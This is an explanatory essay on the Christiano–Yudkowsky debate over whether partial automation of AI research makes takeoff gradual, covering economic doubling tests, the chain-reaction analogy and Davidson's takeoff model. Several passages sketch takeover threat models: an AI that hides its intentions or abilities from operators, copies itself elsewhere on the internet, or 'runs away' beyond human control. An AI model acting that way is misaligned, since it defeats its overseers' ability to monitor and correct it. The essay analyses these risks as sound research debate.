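# Will partial automation of AI research smooth takeoff? Christiano versus Yudkowsky

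## What was in dispute, and Christiano's case for gradual acceleration

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who study the risks of AI have argued about how fast this transition will be since at least 2008, and much of the argument is about AI's role in AI research. AI systems already do some of the work of building better AI systems. If they take over more of that work, progress could speed up gradually and visibly. Or their partial help could change little until one system becomes able to improve itself without people and far surpasses all others within days.

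Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued for gradual acceleration in "Takeoff speeds", an essay posted on his blog in February 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects a sudden jump. He defended that view against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a long, mostly scornful section-by-section commentary on Christiano's essay in a chatroom. Christiano joined late that evening, and they argued until after midnight. MIRI published the log almost unedited (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), and the two men spend a good part of it working out what the other means.

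Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly agreed about what a superintelligent AI could do. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short summary of his essay, Christiano wrote that the dispute was about the period before such an AI is built. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then. He thought other people pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. If Christiano is right, people can test safety methods on systems somewhat below human level and see what goes wrong, whereas on Yudkowsky's view the methods have to work the first time.

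Partial automation is the stage at which AI does some of the tasks in AI research and people do the rest. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. The term often suggests a single program rewriting its own code. In I. J. Good's similar 1965 account of an "intelligence explosion", a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of the loop, applies the term more widely, even when humans still do almost all the work. The wider usage suits this dispute because Christiano claims that the loop starts long before AI can run it alone.

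### Smooth is not slow

Christiano called his own position "slow takeoff", a name that has confused people ever since. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, in definitions collected in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate by those definitions, because in his essay he expected the whole process to take only a few years. He thought the world would change so quickly that people could easily mishandle it. Alexander reports in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that Tom Davidson, who built one of the best-known models of takeoff, also dislikes the label because a "slow" takeoff can be fast. "Smooth" is a better word for a takeoff in which research speed and AI's effects rise without a sudden jump,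 even if they rise quickly.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would finish doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled, and that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff counts as fast. Alexander notes that world output currently doubles about every 25 years, a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. So Christiano was predicting several years of growth far outside modern experience before growth became even more extreme. Yudkowsky readily predicted the reverse, since he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI abruptly ended the world.

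AI Impacts applied the test to history, searching estimates of world output that reach back well before 10,000 BC for any doubling not preceded by one that took at most four times as long. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Christiano had at first described his threshold as faster than any plausible precedent. He withdrew that claim when a commenter pointed to these cases, though he doubted the data.

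A more serious problem is that the test measures the economy, and AI can improve smoothly without passing it. Christiano worked through the simplest case in a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that people produce a steady 100 units while AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 100, the total is 200, and a year later it is 400, the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI output reached 100, it was a little over 1 and the total was about 101. The economy therefore almost exactly doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling began, and any growth in human output would be enough to pass the test.

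If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only a third of human output (the total goes from 133 to 267), and the economy grew by only 33% in the four years before that. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though AI output grew exponentially at a constant rate throughout. Christiano thought real economies would change less abruptly, because people and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts search, argued more broadly in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output is overrated as a measure for this question.

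Christiano was never certain of his side. In online discussion of the conversations, he gave a fast takeoff, by his own economic test, about a 30% chance, and the kind of world Yudkowsky imagined perhaps 10–20%. In the later comment with the tripling example, he raised the chance of a fast takeoff to 40–50%. But nearly all of that probability was now on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, and his probability of a leap out of nowhere had fallen below 10%, so the higher figure was not a concession to Yudkowsky.

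### Why a worse AI should come first, and matter

Christiano's 2018 argument starts from the claims that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle more or less any intellectual task a person can.) Hardly anyone disputes that worse versions come first, in some sense, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about impact. Christiano thought the history of technology supported that claim well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said there were strong arguments for expecting a jump in that case, but he had found no comparable arguments for AI.

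Christiano expects early versions to be useful partly because developers want them to be. Suppose some ingredient, such as the ability to learn any subject, makes an AI far more valuable. Developers will add it as soon as they can, even if the system is slower or more expensive as a result. The ingredient will therefore first appear in a crude machine that does not yet do much with it. Evolution did not work this way on chimpanzees, and Christiano uses this difference to explain the huge gap between chimpanzees and humans, an example Yudkowsky relies on heavily.

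Financial incentives also favor gradual acceleration. Christiano argues in the essay that if somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train an AI that would only transform the world, and make enormous profits for six months. Investors who anticipate this fund the intermediate systems. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he estimated 2021 spending at around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, plus roughly $100 billion on computer hardware research, and that he expected something like trillions by the time matters became critical.

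Christiano argued that heavy spending smooths progress because the leading teams have already taken the easy gains. He used this to explain AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind whose leap in playing strength at the board game Go was one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. He said such leaps happen when a large laboratory enters a field previously led by individual programmers, and even then they are worth only a few years of ordinary progress. He still expected individual projects to have sudden breakthroughs all the time, but he did not expect these to take anyone far past a frontier where hundreds of billions of dollars had already been spent.

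This is a claim about how investors will behave, and it could turn out false. Christiano conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year. The argument also assumes that the money will go to the work that produces the decisive system. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought that system might be a prototype outside the main effort.

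Christiano used this argument to answer the worry about recursive self-improvement. He expected AI that speeds up AI research slightly to come first, then AI that speeds it up significantly, and only then AI that speeds it up radically. He thought this sequence had begun, although in September 2021 OpenAI's code-writing model Codex was new and, in his opinion, not yet useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", with programming becoming much faster well before any runaway self-improvement.

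### The crossover

Christiano argued that at some point on this path, people and AI together would get twice as much AI research done as people would alone. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if AI designed a chip that let people write a paper in one month instead of two, or if everything doubled in speed except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the output of the entire field, given its actual bottlenecks. He said he would be wrong if human gatekeepers held research back so much that the doubling never came.

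They also disagreed about whether anyone can measure the speed of research. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or holding spending fixed and watching the quality of the results. Yudkowsky thought graphs of these measures would be nice to have but saw no reason to believe they tracked anything important.

If we accept this measurement, the rest of the argument is arithmetic. If people do *x* research and AI does *y*, and we assume for simplicity that the two add up, the total is twice *x* exactly when *y* equals *x*. AI therefore doubles the speed of research when its contribution matches people's. Before then, *y* may be growing fast, but it is a small part of the total and few people notice. If *x* stays fixed and *y* doubles every year, total research grows by 11% in the year AI goes from an eighth of the human contribution to a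 quarter, by 33% in the year AI draws level, and by 50% in the year after that. Christiano called this "a somewhat rapid change in derivative". The speed-up is marked but takes years, though he expected the extra research to shorten AI's own doubling time too, which would make it sharper.

Until AI overtakes people at AI research, people do most of that research, so AI improves at about the rate human researchers can manage. Christiano estimated that at the point of overtaking, AI would take something like a year to double its impact, rather than weeks. He found it hard to see how the overtaking could happen at a very different speed. He argued that AI should overtake people when it improves about as fast as they can improve it, and asked Yudkowsky why this would happen only once AI's doubling time was 10 seconds. He compared this to predicting that human culture would begin to outpace biological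 evolution only once culture had become infinitely fast.

The same reasoning can be applied backwards from any proposed catastrophe. If a system can run away in a day, on Christiano's view there was a system years earlier that could have run away in a month, and it would have run away first. For a system that runs away in 10 seconds to be the one that overtakes humanity, all its slower predecessors must have contributed next to nothing or never existed. Much of Yudkowsky's case consists of reasons this could be true.

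Christiano himself thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started. The unused ability would accumulate and then take effect all at once. His smooth curve therefore depends on people using partial automation as it becomes available. In 2022 he added that when AI is doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems should be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year elsewhere in the economy, and more likely about a trillion.

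### Six months, then three

None of this makes the end of the process leisurely, as Christiano's own numbers show. Once AI has doubled the speed of research, he told Yudkowsky, it might take another 6 months to double it again, and then 3 months for the next doubling. If the times keep halving, the next takes 1.5 months, and the whole endless series has a finite sum:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − ½) = 12 months

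Each doubling takes half as long as the last because every doubling of research speed is assumed to take the same amount of research, which a field working twice as fast finishes in half the time. After four doublings, a little over 11 months in, research would be running 16 times as fast as at the start of the year. The tenth doubling would take less than nine hours. Later in the conversation, Christiano used doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months, a series that sums to two years if the halving continues.

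The assumption may well be too generous, because discoveries often get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. If each doubling required 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each would take three quarters as long as the last (6 months, then 4.5, then about 3.4), and the total would be 24 months instead of 12. If each required more than twice as much research as the one before, each would take longer than the last, and the acceleration would die away.

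No real process completes an infinite series of doublings in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a finite date for infinite growth as a sign that the model must stop describing reality at some point before that date. Growth can head for such a date only if the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Once it can shrink no further, the super-exponential phase probably ends. But even if the series stopped after the fourth doubling, research would have sped up sixteenfold in under a year without a jump at any point. On Christiano's account, the warning comes from the years before, when AI was doing a tenth of the research, then a quarter, then half.

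## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump, and the replies

In the commentary that opens *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, Yudkowsky argued against the claim that a worse AI must already have changed the world a good deal before a better one arrives. He expected that people would always be able to find forerunners of a dangerous system in hindsight, but this did not reassure him, because the forerunners might have had very little effect on the world.

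### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Yudkowsky argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. His other example was the first atomic pile, the stack of uranium and graphite in which physicists in Chicago started a self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942. An hour earlier, the pile could almost sustain one, but it was useless as a source of power.

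Yudkowsky thought impact might not grow in proportion to technology, for two reasons. First, a small addition to the technology can bring a large gain in ability. AlphaGo added little to the standard AI components it was built from, but it broke the trend in Go. Second, a small gain in ability can have a large effect. An AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, while an AI that could hide all of them would act on them. A large gain can also have little effect, as when a vaccine is designed in an hour instead of a day but approval still takes up most of the time.

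Yudkowsky's main example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes after the two lines split. Yet human brains, which evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, can also design nuclear plants. He inferred that a small change to a mind can sometimes produce many new abilities at once.

Christiano replied that evolution, unlike AI developers, was not selecting for usefulness, and that traits that are not being selected for can change abruptly. The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims, either of which could be false. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. The second is that people will keep optimising for whatever makes AI more capable.

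Yudkowsky thought the reply showed only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence. He complained that Christiano then went back to assuming smooth progress by default, although human intelligence, the one known case, had not developed smoothly. The complaint is reasonable, because the reply weakens the evidence for a jump without providing any for a smooth path. Christiano has to draw that evidence from the history of other technologies.

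The example became less clear a week later, in a follow-up conversation between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, along with changes of a kind already under way in other primates. Yudkowsky answered that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than we can. He concluded that hominids must have had better algorithms. Cotra pointed out that this was an argument for better algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, not specifically between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said his model did not require an improvement between chimpanzees and humans in the same way, though he still expected many genes affecting brain circuitry to have changed in that period.

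A later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the human jump to culture. Most of what an animal learns dies with it. Once people could pass on what they learned, they could draw on vastly more learning than one lifetime allows, a gain the essay puts at a factor of roughly a billion. It argues that AI has no comparable untapped source of learning. Each leading model already uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so even perfect reuse of the computation spent on old models would not speed up progress nearly as much.

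Christiano conceded more on AlphaGo than on any other example. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. He thought the first AlphaGo, which beat a professional in 2015, was close to that trend. But its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years' progress in about five. He first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend, after allowing for better hardware. He then settled on about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He still attributed the lead to how little effort had gone into Go before DeepMind worked on it. If he is right, a ten-year lead is possible in a neglected field, and the question becomes whether the research that leads to the decisive AI will be neglected too.

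### A prototype off to one side

Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might be a strange, powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate much AI research, either because earlier versions were not good enough or because large companies had not adopted them. He argued that heavy spending on AI would not prevent this if the money went to the wrong part of the field. Most of the money being spent on transport at the time contributed nothing to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. A trillion dollars could go into AI while somebody spent a billion on a method that nobody else had spent even a hundred million on.

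He compared Christiano's assumption with a world that has no "secrets", in the sense used by the investor Peter Thiel: important things that people could know but few do. In such a world everybody knows which line of research will pay off, and investors fund it as soon as it does. Yudkowsky admitted that AI could turn out like this, as chipmaking more or less has, but he did not see why anyone should assume it. (He expected everybody to die in that case as well.)

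One of Yudkowsky's illustrations does include some partial automation. A laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, where it tentatively helps build smaller AIs. The developers then apply the next version to itself, and the result is much better at redesigning AI. They get excited and give it ten times the computing power. It becomes more general, realises that it should hide its abilities, and builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky insisted that this was only one possible path. But AI could help with AI research in this way before a jump without smoothing takeoff, because the help might be brief and confined to one company.

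Christiano did not expect a prototype to cause a sudden jump. He argued that new inventions start out bad, and that an industry has usually grown up around them by the time they are good enough to matter. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to become much better before it was important. Nuclear weapons were the closest historical match to what Yudkowsky expected, but even they took years, tens of billions of dollars and a country responsible for about 35% of world spending on munitions.

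He also thought that if a prototype could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky disagreed because he expected regulation and general sluggishness to keep such products off the market. He said the company that ended the world might have been able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would have ended a few years before the car won approval. This answer is consistent, but it removes one of the few ways to check his view in advance.

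Christiano also replied that a system that could run away in a month should exist years before one that could do it in a day. In the follow-up conversation, he suggested asking how long any given AI would take to run away by itself, and guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, it would take about five years to go from a month to a day, and about 13 to go from two years to two hours. The slower system would therefore have finished running away long before the faster one existed.

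Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to run away in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but he did not agree that the gap between them would clearly be more than two years. If the gap is shorter, the faster system can overtake the slower one before it finishes.

All three agreed that some AI systems, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, could never run away, however long they ran. At some point in the development of AI, the time needed to run away must fall from infinity to a finite number. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to fall at once to a fairly small number, whereas Christiano expected a large number that would then keep shrinking. Christiano said this was "probably the main important disagreement". His halving time was only a guess from general progress in hardware and software, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

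### "After the end of the world"

When Christiano talked about AI doing all AI research and development, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so does not happen. He added that he did not want to be too definite before he understood what Christiano meant.

Yudkowsky objected to the idea of complete automation but was much more open to partial automation. Later that evening he said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. The widespread use of AI to write code therefore does not refute him, although it weakens the argument that companies will fail to adopt such tools.

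Yudkowsky had a more basic doubt about the crossover argument, in which AI overtakes people when it is about as fast as they are at improving AI. He did not think "as fast as" had a clear meaning, and asked when hominid intelligence was exactly as fast as evolution. He had a vague feeling that AI had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what he would put on the vertical axis of the graph.

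Christiano suggested measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human input. Yudkowsky asked whether any such measure would have captured the change in quality that many people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano conceded that if you reject the idea of a speed of AI progress, it is hard to say what automating that progress would mean. But doubt about measurement also weakens Yudkowsky's own case, because he needed a trend to say that AlphaGo had broken it, and Go is unusual in having agreed ratings.

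### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

To the claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, Yudkowsky answered that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. This factor, written *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron in a pile gives rise to. If *k* is 0.999, a single neutron leads to

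1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

neutrons in total, counting itself, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.001, the number per generation keeps growing. It is 2.7 times larger after 1,000 generations and about 22,000 times larger after 10,000. The two piles are hard to tell apart at first, since after 100 generations one has about 10% fewer neutrons than it started with and the other about 10% more.

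Yudkowsky had used this comparison for years. He called it an "inexact analogy" in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and said in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that he intended no argument by analogy. The 2013 paper uses *k* to sort the possible outcomes. With *k* below one, an AI's improvements to itself peter out. With *k* slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the economy, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. An explosion requires *k* well above one and an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

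The real pile shows why the speed of reinvestment matters. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, took it to a *k* of 1.0006. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at this *k* takes about 1,155 generations in both cases, so the second reaction would be 1,200 times as fast only because its generations are shorter.

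Crossing the threshold therefore determines whether growth continues, but the speed of growth also depends heavily on how long each generation lasts. With *k* at 1.001, growing 2.7-fold would take 500 years if a generation of AI lasted six months, and 17 minutes if it lasted one second. Besides a threshold, Yudkowsky's argument needs either short generations or a *k* that rises well above one. He thought AI would have both, because it could read its own code, make copies of itself and experiment on the copies.

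Another difference is that extra neutrons do not change a pile's *k*, which depends on the bricks and control rods, while a smarter AI might raise its own *k* by becoming a better researcher or lower it by using up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that you cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a model that includes both the threshold and the delay. Its version of *k* is a reproduction number,

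R = χa ÷ σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, *χ* is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. But the growth rate of this extra progress passes smoothly through zero as R crosses one, so progress in a system that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration.

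However much research people and AI do, the extra progress also cannot grow faster than ln R ÷ τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to produce better research. If τ is half a year and R is 2, the extra progress can double no faster than every six months. If R is 1.1 with the same delay, doubling takes more than three and a half years.

Burtsev ran the model with several strengths of feedback, using arbitrary markers for AGI and superintelligence. Without feedback, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years. In three runs that cross the threshold, it takes about 12 years, 2.7 years and a little over five months. On these figures, we can't infer much about how sudden the takeoff will be from the fact that AI has crossed the threshold.

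These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev fixed the delay at half a year, chose the feedback strengths to produce different outcomes, and assumed both that progress gets harder without limit as AI approaches a ceiling and that the share of each gain that survives development rises smoothly. The model therefore cannot show that Yudkowsky is wrong about a jump. A breakthrough that lifted the ceiling would raise R at once, and an AI that could rebuild itself in a day would face a limit about 180 times higher than under the half-year delay.

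### Thresholds without self-improvement

The argument resumed in 2022 with *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, in which Soares, who then ran MIRI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger defended the attention MIRI had given to the idea. They said the important conclusion was that sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave people far behind, even if it did not start as a program designed to rewrite itself.

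Christiano replied in the comments that the key question was how long AI takes to make an improvement of a given size, not when *k* passes one. Even very weak systems can pass that threshold, he argued, and he expected AI to do so well before takeoff, while human researchers were still making faster progress. He also asked why AI should be so much better at improving AI than at other work. Yudkowsky's older writing had suggested that an AI might have a special sense for code that people lack, but the systems that had since learned to program worked in much the same style as people, with the same tools.

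Soares answered that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He argued that natural selection had pushed humans past thresholds, and that a process other than selection or self-improvement then produced most of the gains. He expected that such shocks could happen again. Self-improvement would make such a shock bigger, but it might not matter until after the most dangerous period, since a huge, opaque model is hard to redesign. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had at times confused the self-improvement threshold with others.

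Christiano wondered whether the case for thresholds rested entirely on the example of chimpanzees and humans. One reply was that starting a new science is a step from nothing to something, and that the same human brain turned out to be capable of all the sciences within a few centuries. An AI that became able to do one science might likewise become able to do the others at about the same time.

This reply still relies mostly on the human example, which Christiano had already disputed. But if Soares is right that the jump comes from a new kind of ability, years of gradually faster research need not smooth it, and might just bring it sooner.

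### The main cruxes

- When AI first becomes able to improve itself without people, would it need years to run away, or days?
- Will the decisive system come from the best-funded line of research or from a neglected one?
- Will people use weaker AI widely enough in AI research to speed up the whole field before that system arrives?
- How long does it take for one improvement to lead to the next, and how far can AI shorten that time?
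- Does AI research have an overall speed that anyone can measure and extrapolate?
- Did humans pull away from chimpanzees because small changes to a mind can unlock many abilities at once, or because evolution was not selecting for those abilities?

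## What formal models say about partial automation

In January 2023, Tom Davidson tried to quantify several of these cruxes. His report for Open Philanthropy describes the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation in which AI gradually takes over AI research. Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave him feedback. Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but argued that a continuous takeoff could still be very fast.

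### How Davidson's model works

The model is built on effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as much arithmetic, effective compute doubles, just as if the developer had bought twice as many chips. For the largest training run at any given time,

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

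In Davidson's model, effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do all of them would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training one able to do a fifth of them would take 10³². The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴.

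As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on algorithms and chips. It also grows the economy, which leaves more money for training. All of this raises effective compute, so the next AI can do more tasks, while people move to the tasks that AI still can't do.

In Davidson's model, investment speeds up after a "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp what AI is worth. This happens when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the inputs to hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it hits a ceiling. Alexander notes in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that the model put the wake-up around 2034. In 2023, he already thought that was far too late.

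The returns to research are another input to the model. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could automate the tasks profitably within a year if they made it a priority. The definition therefore measures what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. He chose 20% somewhat arbitrarily, as the level at which AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

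### Where the three years come from

Davidson's best guess is that effective compute in the largest training run must grow 10,000-fold for AI to get from 20% to 100% automation. In a simple calculation where people do all the research, it grows about threefold a year, so this takes eight years. The full simulation includes more bottlenecks, which lengthen the time to about 12 years. Letting AI help with the research and enlarge the economy shortens it to about five.

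Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff took 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 10 months, and another tenth took more than 12 years. The median is below five years partly because some runs assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI has already automated much of that research when takeoff starts.

Partial automation therefore makes takeoff roughly two and a half times as fast. A footnote in the Open Philanthropy report reproduces this figure with a toy model. Let *x* be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose that research runs 1/*x* times as fast as it would without AI, so that it doubles in speed when half the tasks are left. Takeoff is the fall in *x* from 0.8 to zero. At a constant speed of one, this takes 0.8 units of time. At speed 1/*x*, each small step takes only *x* times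 as long, and the total is

∫ *x* d*x* from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32

which is 2.5 times shorter.

By the same calculation, in a five-year takeoff, going from 20% to 30% automation takes 14 months, while going from 90% to 100% takes about four weeks. Automation rises without jumps, but someone who judged the pace from the early stages would badly underestimate the speed of the last ones.

Christiano's crossover, where people and AI together do twice as much research as people would alone, comes early in this process. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that by the start of takeoff AI would have automated 20–40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his formulas, research speed doubles at between 21% and 50% automation, depending on how much AI labour is available.

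We can also apply Christiano's economic test to the simulations. The median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. If we interpolate roughly between these figures, output grows by about 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. That narrowly counts as a fast takeoff, although every curve in the model is smooth. Davidson thought these growth rates were too high because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

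He expected such delays to matter much more in the wider economy than in AI research, where there are fewer regulators and no wary customers. He thought AI, if safe, might take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing over 95%. He also gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. Regulation could therefore keep AI out of the growth figures, as Yudkowsky expects, even while laboratories automate a good deal of their own work.

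### Which inputs matter, and how good they are

The most important input to Davidson's model is how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do everything. When he lowered his median for this from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. If the requirement is low, the gap can't be very wide, and developers can cross much of it just by using a larger share of the world's chips. The next most important input is the size of the gap, followed by how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel, and by the returns to software research.

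Davidson's evidence on the gap is thin, as he says. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two orders of magnitude. He settled on four, but thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the report objected to this way of combining the evidence. The reviewer argued that the gap is between the easiest task for AI and the hardest, so comparisons within a single field, or between people, can at best give a minimum. The estimate should therefore be the highest of these minimums rather than something in the middle. The reviewer concluded that the gap might be wider than Davidson thought, and takeoff slower, if a model of this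 kind applies at all.

Another problem is that Davidson's code derives the whole curve linking effective compute to automation from the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap. Making the hardest tasks harder can therefore make the easiest ones easier, and there is no good reason why it should. If you decide that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more effective compute than you thought, but leave the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the code makes the easiest 5% of tasks more than ten times easier, and the wake-up comes about two and a half years sooner.

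The basic result is less uncertain than these inputs. When Alexander tried different settings in the online version, the date of human-level AI changed a lot, but the acceleration was hard to eliminate. To eliminate it by changing a single setting, he had to assume that extra researchers barely help, or that bottlenecks are far more severe than economists usually find. He added that 100 million AI workers would be so unusual that past experience might not apply.

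None of this can refute Yudkowsky, because the model assumes that ability rises continuously with effective compute and that AGI will come from improving and enlarging the present kind of AI. It leaves out the possibility of a prototype that is built on a new principle and needs a thousandth of the computing power. Alexander concluded that the report mostly assumes MIRI's concerns away.

Davidson put about 6% on a jump of more than ten years' progress somewhere around the human range, and raised his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year accordingly. He also tried to repair Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees. He imagined that evolution had been selecting for speed all along and had produced cheetahs and falcons, then produced humans, who are slow but go on to build cars and rockets. Christiano could not then reply that evolution wasn't selecting for the trait in question. Davidson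 thought the argument was two or three times as likely to come up in a world where some new technique suddenly makes AI vastly better, but he didn't give it much weight, because nobody has observed this imaginary evolution and AI research works differently.

The reviewer was much more worried about jumps, and thought that some new trick might carry AI "over the finish line in the next few years". The reviewer gave the example of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, and saw it as a change in kind that measures of algorithmic efficiency would miss.

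The reviewer also doubted that better algorithms multiply computing power by the same amount at every scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gains more from extra computing power than the design it replaced. Its advantage would be about 150 times larger at 10³⁶ operations than at 10²⁴. An idea with modest benefits in a small experiment could therefore produce very large gains at scale, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Davidson's.

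### Removing the last people

Christiano claimed in 2018 that just before people drop out of a process, they will be improving its output modestly, not acting as a bottleneck that suddenly disappears. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how cars replaced horses or how humans stopped mattering in Go, though he said it had little to do with his own view.

A small calculation can test the claim. Suppose AI supplies 100 times as much labour on each automated task as people used to, and people divide their labour evenly among the remaining tasks. If AI has automated a share *f* of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human labour as before. At 90% automation, for instance, people do a tenth of the tasks and put ten times as much work into each.

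How fast research goes then depends on whether more work on one task can make up for less on another. If every task is indispensable, research moves at the speed of the slowest task. If tasks substitute for one another as in a geometric average, the speed is

100^*f* × (1/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

Economists use a number called ρ to describe how output depends on different tasks. It is zero when output is a geometric average of the work done on each task, and it falls without limit as tasks become indispensable. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which lies between these two cases.

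| Share of tasks automated | Every task indispensable | Davidson's best guess (ρ = −0.5) | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast | 6 | 14 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 79 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

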